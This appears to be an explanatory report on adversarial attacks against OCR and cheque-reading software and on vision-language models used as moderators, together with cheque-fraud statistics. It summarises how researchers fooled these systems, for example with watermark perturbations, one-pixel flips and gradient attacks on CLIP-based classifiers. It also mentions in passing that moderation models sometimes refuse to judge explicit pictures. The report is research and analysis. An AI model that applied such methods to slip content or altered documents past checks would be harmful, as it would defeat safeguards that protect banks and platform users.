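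The altered images did not fool two other OCR programs, an older version of Tesseract and OCRopus. The older Tesseract splits a line into separate characters before reading them. OCRopus binarises its input, which removed almost the entire perturbation. This agrees with Graese and colleagues' earlier finding for single digits.

### Changes disguised as watermarks

Printed text usually sits on clean white paper, where even faint noise is noticeable. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, tried to disguise the noise by confining it to the shape of a watermark, or to the edges of the characters, where it resembled a printing defect.

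The researchers attacked an open-source Chinese OCR model whose inner workings they knew. They chose 158 sentences containing a character that looks much like its opposite, such as "left" and "right", and altered images of the sentences to try to make the model read the opposite character. They then gave the same images to Tesseract, which they had not used to compute the changes.

| Where the changes could go | Intended misreading, original target | Intended misreading, Tesseract | Any misreading, Tesseract |
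|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the image | 92.4% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Inside the shape of a watermark | 60.8% | 19.0% | 88.0% |
| Inside a visible grey watermark | 55.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Along the edges of the characters | 87.3% | 19.6% | 83.5% |
| Plain watermark, no attack | Not applicable | Not applicable | 17.1% |

Tesseract misread most of the altered sentences, but seldom in the way the attacker intended. Three different methods each produced the intended misreading in 30 or 31 of the 158 sentences, so success may have depended more on the sentence than on the method. Transfer was reliable enough here for an attacker who only wants to spoil a document, but not for a fraudster who wants the software to read a particular number.

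The Chinese model also misread 37.9% of sentences with an ordinary watermark across them, so a misread watermarked document is poor evidence of an attack.

Chen and Xu also tested whether cleaning up the images would help. A three-by-three median filter, the same kind that Coelho and colleagues' cheque reader applies first, cut the intended misreadings to under 3%. But it also blurred the characters so badly that the model misread more than 95% of the altered sentences. The filter might do less harm to a cheque with thicker pen strokes, though a bank would have to test that on its own images.

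In a follow-up paper, *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu placed the watermark over the letters they wanted to change. With full knowledge of Calamari, an English OCR program, they produced the reading they wanted every time, whether they changed one letter or a whole word. The grey watermark reduced the contrast between the letters and the page, which helped them, and the changes were about 60% smaller than on a white background.

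Chen and colleagues also moved the watermark about ten pixels to the right, so that it no longer touched the target letter. They could still change that letter in 36–45% of cases in four typefaces and 83% in Courier, because the program uses neighbouring letters to help identify each one. Deleting a letter took less alteration than replacing or adding one, but deletion would be of little use to someone paying in a cheque who wanted to increase the amount.

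These watermarks depend on fine shades of grey, which binarisation would remove, so anyone attacking a cheque reader would have to work in black and white from the start.

### Pixels that can only be black or white

Balkanski and colleagues designed their attack for images made only of black and white pixels. Each pixel can only flip from one to the other, so no change can be faint. A flipped pixel looks like a speck of dirt on blank paper and like a pinhole inside a pen stroke.

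Changes are least noticeable on the border between ink and paper, because pen strokes already have slightly ragged edges. Balkanski and colleagues therefore changed only pixels on that border, and capped the changes at a fraction of the number of ink pixels in an average character. This restriction leaves far fewer pixels to choose from, and the attack has to change slightly more of them.

Without the border restriction, the researchers could make an ordinary neural network misread 80% of handwritten digits by flipping at most seven of the 784 pixels. The restricted attack did almost as well. The imaginary digit reader described earlier would have needed 31 flips of average weight, so the real network evidently depended heavily on a few pixels.

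They also attacked Tesseract with 100 printed four-letter English words. They counted an attack as a success only if Tesseract misread the word as another dictionary word, since a meaningless string would be easy to reject. Flipping one pixel was enough for about half of the words. The researchers had to choose that pixel carefully, because when they tried each pixel of the word "idle", most flips increased Tesseract's confidence in the correct reading.

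Binarisation had defeated Song and Shmatikov's changes and those that Graese and colleagues tested, but both sets of changes used shades of grey. Balkanski and colleagues showed that binarisation protects much less well against an attack designed with it in mind.

### Classifiers that resist large changes

The same paper proves that no attack can promise to fool every classifier of black-and-white images with a small number of flips. For images with *d* pixels and *m* classes, a simple classifier exists in which every class contains at least one image whose label survives

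*d*/4 − ½√(2*d* ln *m*)

flipped pixels. With 784 pixels and ten classes, that is 196 − 30, or about 166.

To see why, suppose each class has a template, a random pattern of black and white pixels, and the classifier assigns each image to the class whose template it most resembles. Two random patterns differ in about half of their pixels. If an image is identical to its own template, an attacker must flip half of those differing pixels, or about a quarter of the image, before another template matches it equally well. The amount subtracted in the formula allows for templates that happen to be more alike than average.

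The guarantee covers only the most robust image in each class, which in this construction is random static that no one would write on a cheque. Balkanski and colleagues also describe a two-class classifier that roughly reports whether an image is mostly black or mostly white. They prove that a random image withstands at least √*d*/8 flips on average, which is only 3.5 for 784 pixels. The proofs show that attackers have no universal guarantee of success, but they don't show that the software a bank uses is safe. The digit readers and Tesseract were easy to fool in practice.

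### Two readers and one wrong sum

For a test closer to real cheques, the researchers used a public collection of 5,793 handwritten amounts from a Uruguayan bank. They trained their own software to read these figures and could make it misread nearly all the amounts they attacked. But their software read only the figures, whereas modern cheque software also checks them against the amount written in words.

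A hypothetical example shows how much this check can help. Suppose an attack makes each of the two readers err independently half the time, and a reader that errs returns one of the same ten wrong sums at random. Both readers are correct in 25% of cases. Both err in another 25%, and they return the same wrong sum in a tenth of those, or 2.5% of all cases. In the remaining 72.5%, they disagree and the software flags the cheque. With only one reader, the attack would produce an unflagged wrong sum in 50% of cases.

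Balkanski and colleagues first lowered both readers' confidence in the true amount. They then chose a wrong amount to which both readers already assigned a fairly high probability, and altered the cheque to steer both towards it. They tested this attack on software they had licensed from companies that supply cheque-reading systems to major American banks.

The attack worked on 19 of 111 cheques, or 17.1%. Because the sample is small, the rate for similar cheques could plausibly be from 11% to 25%. If the attacks on the two readers succeeded equally often and independently, each would have worked about 41% of the time, since 0.41 × 0.41 is about 0.17. The attack on a single reader of Uruguayan amounts had worked nearly every time. The programs differ in other ways, but the need for both readers to agree probably explains much of the gap.

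In the paper's main example, the software read a cheque for $401 as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both the figures and the words. It also misread cheques for $562 as $862, $72 as $92 and $2 as $3. In the paper's high-confidence successes, the attack flipped an average of about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on images 1,000 pixels wide.

Finding those pixels took an average of 1,615 queries for the figures and 8,757 for the words, or more than 10,000 per cheque. The legal amount, which is written in words, was a second obstacle for an attacker and took over five times as many queries as the figures.

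The paper reports that 76.5% of the successful attacks were high-confidence, but no whole number of cheques out of 19 gives that percentage (14 would be 73.7% and 15 would be 78.9%). Thirteen out of 17 does, so the researchers may have left two cheques out of this calculation or used an earlier count. Whether the number was 13, 14 or 15, roughly 12–14% of the 111 cheques produced a high-confidence wrong amount.

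### How powerful a method of fraud?

Balkanski and colleagues showed that cheque software of the kind banks buy can misread the amount, sometimes with high confidence, after changes that are difficult to see. They call their attack "a powerful method to perform financial fraud", but they report no deposit, so the experiment ended with the software's reading, before any payment.

The attack depended on information that a bank's customer does not normally have. The licensed software returned its confidence after every query, so the researchers could see whether the last flipped pixel had helped. A customer also could not deposit the same cheque 10,000 times without attracting attention, so a criminal would need access to the same software outside the bank. Balkanski and colleagues note that access is limited and that each query is expensive. They do not report testing whether a cheque altered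 to fool one product would fool another, or the same product with a bank's own settings.

"High confidence" is also a generous description, because it means a score of at least 50% for both amounts. If the Panamanian bank's cheque-scanning application used the example threshold of 80 from its help page, a score of 50 would leave the amount field blank for a person to fill in. The 12–14% may therefore include cheques that a bank would have referred to a clerk, although scores from different products may not be comparable. The $401 cheque scored 80% or more, so it might have gone through.

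The attacker also has limited control over the sum. The attack can only push the software towards an amount that both readers already rate as plausible. Each published example changes a single digit, for a gain of between $1 and $300. The paper counts an attack as successful whenever both readers return the same wrong amount, even if it is smaller than the amount written on the cheque.

Graese and colleagues gave two main reasons in 2016 for thinking cheques safe. One was binarisation, the conversion of images to black and white. Balkanski and colleagues answered this well with an attack that worked on images that were already black and white. The other reason was that a scanner or camera never reproduces every pixel of a paper cheque. Balkanski and colleagues reply that an attacker could avoid printing and photographing the cheque, and Graese and colleagues had already accepted that their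 argument does not cover images that come directly from the attacker. But Balkanski and colleagues report no test of submitting images directly, and no test in which they printed an altered cheque and captured it again, so the second objection still stands for paper cheques.

Printing would probably weaken this attack considerably. At 200 dots per inch, one pixel is about an eighth of a millimetre wide. The altered pixels lie along the edges of pen strokes, where small differences in light or position decide whether a pixel comes out black or white. A new scan would probably undo some of the 27 or so changes and add others. An attacker could use larger changes that survive printing better, as Song and Shmatikov did for their printed word, but they would be easier to see.

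Making the software read the amount an attacker wants does not complete a fraud, because banks have other controls after the amount is read. On this evidence, the attack exploits a real weakness in one component, but "powerful" overstates its usefulness for fraud.

### Transformer-based readers

Many OCR systems developed since these tests use transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. TrOCR, an early example, divides an image of a line of text into patches and then writes out the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It predicts each token from the image and the text it has already produced, so its output depends partly on which words are likely to come next.

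Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the smallest version of TrOCR with full access to its network. For each of the 1,861 handwriting images in a standard test set, they tried to make TrOCR replace one randomly chosen token in its output with the token it ranked tenth most likely. The best of three methods succeeded on 25.7% of the images, and the other two on about 8.5%. In a separate example, they made TrOCR read "A robot may not injure a human being" as "A robot may now injure a human being" without visibly changing the image.

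This success rate is far below the 90% that Song and Shmatikov achieved on Tesseract, but this does not show that transformers are safer, because the tasks were different. Song and Shmatikov chose pairs of words that look alike, whereas the tenth most likely token may look nothing like the original.

Making TrOCR produce any wrong text was much easier than making it produce a chosen one. Beerens and Higham measured this with the character error rate, the number of corrections needed to restore the text divided by its true length. Changes too faint to notice pushed the average rate above 1, so a line of 40 characters would need more than 40 corrections on average. The rate can exceed 1 because TrOCR sometimes added long stretches of invented text. Such errors would help a cheque fraudster very little, because even the 1998 cheque reader discarded any string that could not be a sum of money.

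### AI systems that answer questions about documents

Newer systems can also find the total on an invoice or answer a question about a contract. Some still run OCR first, then give a second model the words and their positions on the page. Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, tested six families of such models on four sets of documents. They altered the pixels, the recognised text and the boxes marking its position. Altering all three together did some of the worst damage, as did altering whole lines instead of single words. These results are hard to apply to an outsider who can supply only an image, because the OCR program produces the text and the boxes.

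Other systems go directly from the image to the answer. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these, Pix2Struct and Donut, using 1,000 documents from a collection of real invoices. They were concerned that an AI agent that makes payments might misread an invoice and pay the wrong amount with nobody checking. They report that their attack worked on both systems and could produce either a specific wrong answer they had chosen or any wrong answer.

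The attacker in this experiment knew everything about the model, including how it prepares an image and the exact question it would receive. Pintore and colleagues accept that this may seem unrealistic and present the results as an upper limit. They had hoped that altering a page to spoil the answers to several questions would also spoil answers to new ones, but it did not seem to. A company that keeps the wording of its questions private would therefore have some protection.

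The largest recent test again used watermarks. Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, printed the word "confidential" repeatedly across document pages and altered only the pixels inside the letters. They computed the changes using the part of the model that processes images, without knowing what questions would be asked. They then put 5,349 questions about 1,285 pages to two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. With the altered watermark, Qwen2.5-VL failed 96.81% of the questions it had answered correctly on the clean pages, and InternVL2.5 failed 71.93%. With an ordinary watermark, the failure rates were 4.01% and 8.90% respectively.

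Fifteen volunteers judged all the original text readable on about 98% of the altered pages, compared with 99% of the clean ones.

Han and colleagues moved the watermark into the empty parts of the page, leaving only about 1% of its strokes over text. Qwen still failed on 99% of the questions, so the watermark did not work mainly by covering up words. InternVL failed on only 22%. It processes a page as separate tiles plus a small overview, which may stop a change in one corner from affecting how the model reads another.

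A third system, MinerU2.5, converts whole pages into text by first working out the layout and then reading each area. The altered watermarks raised its error score, on which 0 is perfect, from 0.06 to 0.84. But on a sample of 200 pages, most of the errors disappeared when the researchers gave it the layout from the clean page and let it read the altered image. The attack had mainly stopped MinerU2.5 from finding characters that it could still recognise.

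The attack was much less effective when the page was resized or given to an unrelated model. The table gives the share of questions failed in follow-up tests on samples of 96 to 200 pages.

| Test | Ordinary watermark | Altered watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original page size | 4.23% | 97.62% |
| Qwen, page limited to 1,280 pixels a side | 9.09% | 16.58% |
| InternVL, original page size | 9.42% | 72.02% |
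| InternVL, page limited to 1,280 pixels a side | 10.83% | 48.89% |
| Made for Qwen, given to InternVL | 9.46% | 12.29% |
| Made for InternVL, given to Qwen | 5.20% | 11.35% |
| Made for InternVL, given to a smaller InternVL | 12.06% | 50.07% |

Resizing protected Qwen fairly well, although an attack prepared for several sizes at once raised its failure rate at the smaller size to about 33%. A watermark altered to attack one family of models did only slightly more harm to the other than an ordinary watermark did, so an attacker would need to know roughly which model a company uses. Both models were more than a year and a half old when tested and much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the 96.81% rate cannot be assumed to apply to those systems.

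A failure in this test could be a wrong answer, an irrelevant answer or no answer. In one case, Qwen's output was "100,000,000 pounds" when the page showed 26,761. This error could be costly if nothing else checks the number, but the attacker did not choose the number. The attack is therefore more like those that turned TrOCR's output into nonsense than the one that turned $401 into $701.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, gave the attacker access much closer to an ordinary customer's. They attacked DeepSeek-OCR, an open model that converts pages into text, but used only the text it returned, with no confidence scores or access to the network. After each small change to the image, they measured how much the new text differed from the original and used the difference to guess which changes helped.

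In a pilot on nine English pages, the attack never met the threshold for success, which required the output to lose almost all resemblance to the original. On a demonstration page outside the formal test, the model got stuck in a loop and its output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411. Attempts to rewrite chosen details on Chinese pages did not change the output.

The pilot was small and unfinished, and allowed at most 181 queries per page. The successful attacks on cheques had needed thousands, even with confidence scores to guide them. A longer search might do better against DeepSeek-OCR. But a cheque fraudster without access to the software would have to change a particular detail using only the returned text, and Sun and colleagues did not succeed when they tried this.

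## How cheque fraud is committed, 2014 to 2026

Criminals usually write a false name or sum on a cheque, or print a new cheque, and want the software to read it correctly. In the laboratory attacks on cheques, researchers instead tried to make software misread a genuine amount.

### Stolen post and altered cheques

In the United States, many of the cheques used in fraud come from stolen mail. The Postal Inspection Service received 299,020 complaints of mail theft in the year from March 2020, 161% more than in the previous 12 months, according to *Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud* by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity. The thefts have continued. ABC7 San Francisco's *Elderly SF woman loses $14K in wave of Bay Area mail thefts* (2026) describes thieves emptying a bin of post into their car at a post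 office loading dock.

In February 2023, FinCEN asked financial institutions to mark their reports of this kind of fraud with a code. By the end of August it had received 15,417 marked reports, covering more than $688 million. That figure includes failed attempts and may count some money twice, so it is not a total of losses. The median report involved $14,215.

FinCEN sorted the fraud by what the thieves did with the cheques. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, uses similar categories in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) for all cheque fraud, whether or not the cheque was stolen from the post.

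| Method | US mail-theft reports, February–August 2023 | UK cases, 2025 | UK losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a genuine cheque | 44% | 292 (37%) | £1.9m |
| Making a counterfeit | 26% | 139 (17%) | £0.5m |
| Signing a stolen cheque fraudulently | 20% | 364 (46%) | £1.7m |

The last row combines two kinds of fraud. FinCEN includes cases where a thief simply signed the back of a stolen cheque and paid it in, while UK Finance counts cases where someone forged the account holder's signature.

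Thieves who altered cheques most often changed the payee's name, followed by the amount, which they usually raised. Some crossed out the name and wrote their own, or used correction fluid, methods FinCEN classes as unsophisticated. Others washed the ink off with chemicals and filled in the cheque again, which FinCEN classes as moderately sophisticated. Its most sophisticated category covers criminals who open accounts in almost the same name as the payee, trick victims of romance or job scams into depositing the cheques, or have help from someone inside a bank or the postal service. None of these methods depends on a cheque-reading system misreading the cheque.

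Fraudsters preferred to deposit cheques at cash machines or by remote deposit, because bank staff might have noticed something wrong. Earlier research had found criminals using the messaging app Telegram to recruit people to deposit cheques inside branches, but American Banker's *FinCEN analyzed 15,000 check fraud cases. Here's what they found* notes that FinCEN's data suggest this isn't their preferred method. With remote deposit, nobody at the receiving bank handles the paper, and the customer keeps it, so a dishonest customer can try to deposit the same cheque again elsewhere.

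Cheque fraudsters therefore already take advantage of automation, but mainly because it keeps them away from people.

### Where a deliberate misreading would appear

UK Finance defines a fraudulently altered cheque as a genuine one that a criminal has changed before it is paid in, for example by altering the amount. A cheque with a few pixels changed to fool the software would fit that definition. If the bank worked out what had happened, the cheque would be counted among the 292 cases in the same way as one altered with a pen.

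The bank might easily fail to recognise an adversarial attack. Anyone who looked at the cheque would still see the right amount, so staff could reasonably blame the wrong figure on a software error and correct it without recording a fraud. A successful attack could therefore be counted as "altered" or be missing from the fraud figures. The figures don't rule out that someone has used the technique, though they do show that criminals have plenty of other methods that work.

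### How much cheque fraud there is

The United States has no up-to-date national figure for cheque-fraud losses. Balkanski and colleagues put them at $1.3 billion in 2018. The American Bankers Association used to survey its members about these losses, but its last report appeared in 2020 and used 2018 data, according to OrboGraph (2026), a company that sells cheque-processing software. Since then the industry has relied on banks' reports of suspicious activity, which measure how often banks suspect fraud rather than how much they lose.

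Those reports rose steeply after the pandemic began. FinCEN received more than 350,000 reports of possible cheque fraud in 2021 and more than 680,000 in 2022. The number has since fallen. *2025 SAR Data Across Payment Systems* (Witchey, 2026) counts 475,878 cheque-related reports in 2025, 8.7% fewer than in 2024, although its counting method may differ from FinCEN's.

In January 2026 the Association for Financial Professionals surveyed 465 people who manage money for US organisations. Cheques were the most common target of fraud, with 58% of organisations reporting attempted or actual cheque fraud in 2025 (*2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report Key Highlights*, 2026). Fraudulent electronic debits affected 30% and wire transfer fraud 25%. The association says cheque fraud has declined unevenly over ten years, and thinks the recent fall is probably because companies are writing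 fewer cheques.

The 58% is a share of organisations, so an organisation that received one bad cheque counts as much as one that received hundreds. U.S. Bank's *Fight the battle against payments fraud* wrongly describes it as the share of fraud attacks that involved cheques.

Cheque fraud losses in the United Kingdom peaked at £53.6 million in 2019 and fell to £4.1 million, across 795 cases, in 2025. Both 2025 figures are the lowest UK Finance has ever reported. It says banks stopped another £107.4 million, or 96% of the money criminals tried to take.

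### What happens after the software reads the amount

When a customer pays in a cheque, their bank records the amount and sends it with an image of the cheque to the payer's bank, which takes the money from the payer's account. If software misreads the cheque, the error can get through this exchange, but it is then subject to several controls that don't depend on that software.

Banks usually limit how much a customer can pay in by phone, with lower limits for new accounts. They can also put a hold on a deposit, so that the customer can't withdraw all the money until the payer's bank has had time to refuse the cheque. These controls limit the loss from a bad cheque even if nobody recognises it as bad.

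A more direct check, called positive pay, compares each cheque with the payer's records. A company sends its bank a list of the cheques it has issued, with their numbers and amounts. If a cheque arrives with a different amount, the bank asks the company whether to pay it. Some versions also compare the payee's name, the detail thieves change most often. The service is mainly for businesses, so it does little for someone who writes a few personal cheques a year.

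Private customers have to rely on their statements, which show the amount the bank took and often a picture of the cheque. Companies check their statements too. The Association for Financial Professionals found that the treasury department, which manages a company's cash, was most often credited with discovering fraud.

If the payer disputes a cheque, the payer's bank can return it or claim the money back from the bank that accepted the cheque. That bank can then deduct the money from the depositor's account. If the depositor has already emptied the account and disappeared, one of the banks usually bears the loss. For counterfeits, it is typically the payer's bank, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Reports Check Fraud Amounting to $688 Million Over Six-Month Period* (2024).

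### The $401 cheque

If a customer paid in Balkanski and colleagues' altered image of a $401 cheque and the bank recorded $701, the customer would gain only $300 from the fraud, because they were already entitled to the $401.

A deposit limit probably wouldn't stop a $401 cheque recorded as $701, because $701 is an ordinary sum. A hold would delay the money, but the payer's bank would have no reason to refuse the cheque unless someone compared the image with the recorded amount. If the payer was a company using positive pay, its list of issued cheques would show $401, and the bank would find the mismatch before paying.

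If the payer was a private person, $701 would leave the account, and the statement would show that payment beside a picture of a cheque clearly written for $401, in figures and in words. The complaint would be very easy to prove. It is harder to prove when a thief has washed and rewritten the cheque, because the picture shows the false amount and the victim has to show that the original amount was different.

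The bank would then take back the $300. It would know who had received the money, because the customer had to identify themselves to open the account. If the customer had already spent the $300, they would still owe it to the bank.

The attack's one real advantage is deniability. Cheque readers sometimes misread cheques that nobody has tampered with, so a single $300 error looks like the bank's fault, and the customer can claim not to have noticed. Some payers never read their statements and would miss the error too. The excuse would become less believable if the same customer kept benefiting from misread cheques, and the bank could ask for the original paper to compare with the image.

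A culprit who used a stolen cheque, or an account in someone else's name, would be harder to find. But a thief with a stolen cheque can already change the payee and write in a larger amount by hand. Making the software misread the cheque as well would take more work and bring in very little extra money.

### Skill, cost and return

The simplest alterations in FinCEN's study need a stolen cheque and a pen, while the proposed adversarial attack needs access to cheque-reading software and a way to submit the altered image directly.

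By a rough calculation, using the laboratory attack for fraud would pay poorly. If 17.1% of attempts worked, as in the laboratory, each success gained $300 and no payment was ever reversed, the average return would be about $51 per cheque. This is a generous estimate, since $300 was the largest gain among the published examples. The attack also needed an average of 10,372 queries per cheque. At an invented price of half a cent per query, these would cost about $52, more than the average return.

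Suppose a thief tries to take $14,215, the median in FinCEN's reports, and gets 4% of it on average, roughly the share of attempted cheque fraud that British banks failed to stop in 2025. The average return would be about $570, or eleven times as much. The comparison is crude because it combines figures from two countries and one FinCEN report can cover several cheques. It also leaves out the risk of prison, which is greater for someone who robs a postman. Even so, the proposed attack would need to become much cheaper or more profitable to compete.

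An attacker could gain more from a larger cheque. The average US cheque in 2024 was worth $2,653, according to the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)*. Making the software read the first digit as a 9 would gain the attacker $7,000. But the attacker can't freely choose which wrong amount the software reads. A deposit of more than $9,000 is also more likely to exceed a limit or prompt a hold, and few payers would overlook a missing $7,000.

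Recent American cases suggest that fraud rings put their effort into the deposit and what follows. *A check-fraud ring's playbook, and how banks caught on* (Pape, 2026) describes a Florida ring that drilled its recruits in how to avoid setting off bank alerts. *Check fraud ring stole $7M from nine banks, credit unions* (Pape, 2026) covers a federal indictment that quotes text messages about getting deposits past the banks' fraud controls. The defendants are accused of taking about $7 million. Bringing in that much through misreadings worth $300 each would take about 23,000 successes, or roughly 136,000 attempts at the laboratory success rate.

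### Cheque images made with AI

A criminal could also use an AI image generator to make a picture of a cheque that never existed, or to alter a picture of a real one. Gjomemo and colleagues showed in 2014 that someone could forge a cheque's image before it reached the bank. This differs from an adversarial example because the forger wants the software to read the false amount exactly as it appears.

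There is little reliable evidence of how often criminals use AI to make fake cheques. FinCEN's study of stolen mail predates the best image generators, and UK Finance doesn't count AI-made cheques separately. UK Finance also defines a counterfeit as a cheque printed on non-bank paper, so an unprinted image doesn't quite fit.

The closest recent evidence comes from the Association for Financial Professionals. Among organisations that experienced payment fraud in 2025, 7% reported an attempt using a deepfake (a voice, video or picture faked with AI), 51% reported fraud by outsiders using methods such as forged cheques, stolen cards or false identities, and 20% reported interference with the post. The association says that deepfakes have not yet had a widespread direct effect on payment systems, and that most of those reported imitated people's voices. The 7% therefore does not measure how common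 fake cheque images are. They could be rarer, or they could be going unrecognised among the forged cheques.

According to the Association for Financial Professionals' *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026), only 17% of the organisations surveyed used AI against fraud. The others mostly cited the cost, the immaturity of the technology, or their reliance on banks and existing controls. Of those that used AI, 43% said it helped them identify threats in real time, but this is their opinion of their own tools, not a measurement of how much fraud the tools caught. The survey covers companies that make payments, so it provides little evidence of how many banks use AI to examine the cheques they receive.

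### Fewer cheques, worth more each

Americans are writing far fewer cheques than when researchers first proposed the attack. The Federal Reserve counted 17.0 billion cheque payments in 2015 and 9.2 billion in 2024, a fall of 46%. Their total value fell by only 6%, to $24.45 trillion, because the average cheque is now larger. *Paper Check Usage Is in Freefall* (Nawrocki, 2025) reports, using Atlanta Fed data, that cheques fell from 6% to 2.5% of consumers' payments over the same period.

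Businesses are more reluctant to give up cheques. In the Association for Financial Professionals' survey, 87% of organisations still used cheques in 2025, and 72% of those planned to continue for the foreseeable future. The most common reason given was that suppliers insist on them.

The US government is trying to stop using cheques. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury to stop issuing paper cheques from 30 September that year, as far as the law allows (Federal Register, 2025). One of its stated aims is to protect against fraud. The Treasury has said that it will still send a cheque when there is no other way to pay someone (ABA Banking Journal, *Executive order phases out U.S. Treasury paper checks*, 2025). In 2026 it proposed a rule to narrow the exceptions and invited comments until 15 June (Glenbrook, *Treasury Pushes to Eliminate Paper Checks in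 Federal Payments*).

The order will reduce the total number of cheques only slightly. More than 95% of federal payments were already electronic, according to the government's *Frequently Asked Questions on EO 14247*. The Treasury printed 40.9 million cheques in the 2025 fiscal year, according to PRIA, a service that summarises federal rules. That is less than 0.5% of the cheques Americans use in a year.

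A decision by the Federal Reserve could matter more, because the Fed processes cheques for other banks. It has asked for comments on the future of that service, including whether to reduce it. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, publicly opposed the request because she thought it favoured ending the service while cheques were still important, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Signals Shift as Washington Targets Paper Checks*.

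In 2021, banks filed about 3 reports of suspected cheque fraud for every 100,000 cheque payments. Witchey's figures imply about 521,000 reports in 2024, or nearly 6 per 100,000. If the two counts are comparable, the rate of suspected fraud almost doubled in three years while the number of cheques fell by a sixth.

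## AI models as moderators, 2024 to 2026

Older moderation classifiers learn each rule from labelled examples, so a platform that wants to ban a new kind of picture has to collect many examples and retrain the classifier. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text together, can apply a rule written in ordinary words. Platforms have begun to use these models because they cover more rules and take some account of context, such as words printed across a photograph.

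Many of these models work in two stages. An image encoder turns the pixels into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the picture shows. A language model then takes the embedding and the written rule as input and produces an answer. Because the language model never receives the pixels, an alteration that makes the encoder produce the embedding for a beach makes the language model apply the rule as if the picture showed a beach, even if it interprets the rule correctly.

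Good encoders are expensive to train, so developers often reuse a public one. CLIP, a popular choice, was trained on 400 million pictures paired with text to give a picture and a fitting description similar embeddings. Attackers can download CLIP too, and a change to a picture that misleads it may also mislead products that contain it or were trained on similar data.

General-purpose models have weaknesses as moderators even when nobody attacks them. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMODA*, found that the models tend to describe the whole scene and overlook a small offending detail, and that they miss innuendo and symbols. Sometimes their safety training makes them refuse to judge an explicit picture. The platform must then decide whether to count the refusal as a violation, which adds false alarms, or as a pass, which lets explicit pictures through.

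Bao and colleagues built a system that zooms in on parts of a picture, asks a model for several descriptions, and has a second model check them against the platform's rules. They report accuracy up to 54.3% better than existing methods, but each picture needs several model calls instead of one.

### What Meta has handed over

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move more enforcement to newer AI systems over the next few years. The new tools are built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta says that in early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the earlier systems covered about 80 languages. Meta expects them to work well against drug sales, scams and other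 areas where offenders keep changing tactics, because they adapt quickly to new slang, code words and emoji meanings.

By mid-2026, language models had taken over roughly half of the review requests at Meta that used to go to people, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the company had been using Google's Gemini for this work and has told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

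Replacing human reviewers with language models matters for altered pictures because a person fails in different ways from a classifier. If added noise lowers a picture's score only far enough to avoid automatic removal, the picture still goes for review, and a person will usually recognise the content despite the noise and remove it. If a language model does the review, the noise that misled the classifier may mislead it too. Meta's test figures don't cover this case.

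Meta employees have complained to the Guardian that the AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports the complaints along with Meta's reply that, in its latest tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be accurate, since a better average can hide worse results in particular languages.

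Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, has started research on how platforms can use language models while respecting free expression (Oversight Board, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026).

### Accuracy on unaltered pictures

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public comparison of older classifiers with vision-language models. The team labelled 10,146 pictures, some real and some AI-generated, as safe or unsafe in 11 categories taken from OpenAI's content policy, then tested five older classifiers and three vision-language models from 2023 and 2024. The three labellers agreed only moderately, so no system could have matched the labels perfectly.

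OpenAI's GPT-4V did best, with an F1 score of 0.709 out of 1. Two open models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, scored 0.559 and 0.549. A common pairing of two older classifiers, Q16 for general harm and NudeNet for nudity, scored 0.665 on the categories it could handle. The large models' clearest advantage was therefore that they covered more categories, since three of the five older classifiers covered only one or two.

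GPT-4V's score also depended on the wording of its instructions. It scored 0.61 when asked only to classify the picture as safe or unsafe, and 0.71 when the researchers added the definitions and told it to set its own standards aside.

GPT-4V detected sexual content well, scoring 0.847, but did much worse on hateful content, scoring 0.423 to Q16's 0.533. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of hateful pictures and Q16 missed 30.6%, but GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless pictures in that category, compared with 16.6% for Q16. Both systems missed 58 of the same hateful pictures, including one of a swastika tattoo, so those pictures would have passed either filter without being altered.

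Cost and speed were also obstacles. GPT-4V took about 50 minutes to classify 1,000 pictures, at a cost of $20. At that rate, a million pictures would cost $20,000 and take 35 days if processed one at a time. A large platform receives far more than that. These figures are now old, and OpenAI has since offered a free moderation service for text and images, within usage limits.

### Faint changes computed from the model

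Qu and colleagues also tested how well the systems withstood small changes to an image. They took samples of 500 pictures that each system had classified correctly and changed every pixel by at most a hundredth of the brightness range. One set of changes was random, and the others were made with three methods that use the model's gradient: the single-step gradient sign method; PGD, a version that takes many small steps; and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer.

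The table shows the share of real pictures that five of the systems still classified correctly. The last row is for a version of LLaVA that the researchers trained further and then tested on a mixture of real and AI-generated pictures.

| System | Random noise | Gradient sign | Many small steps | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 (older, uses CLIP) | 100% | 49.7% | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| NSFW_Detector (older, uses CLIP) | 99.9% | 60.3% | 0.1% | 42.3% |
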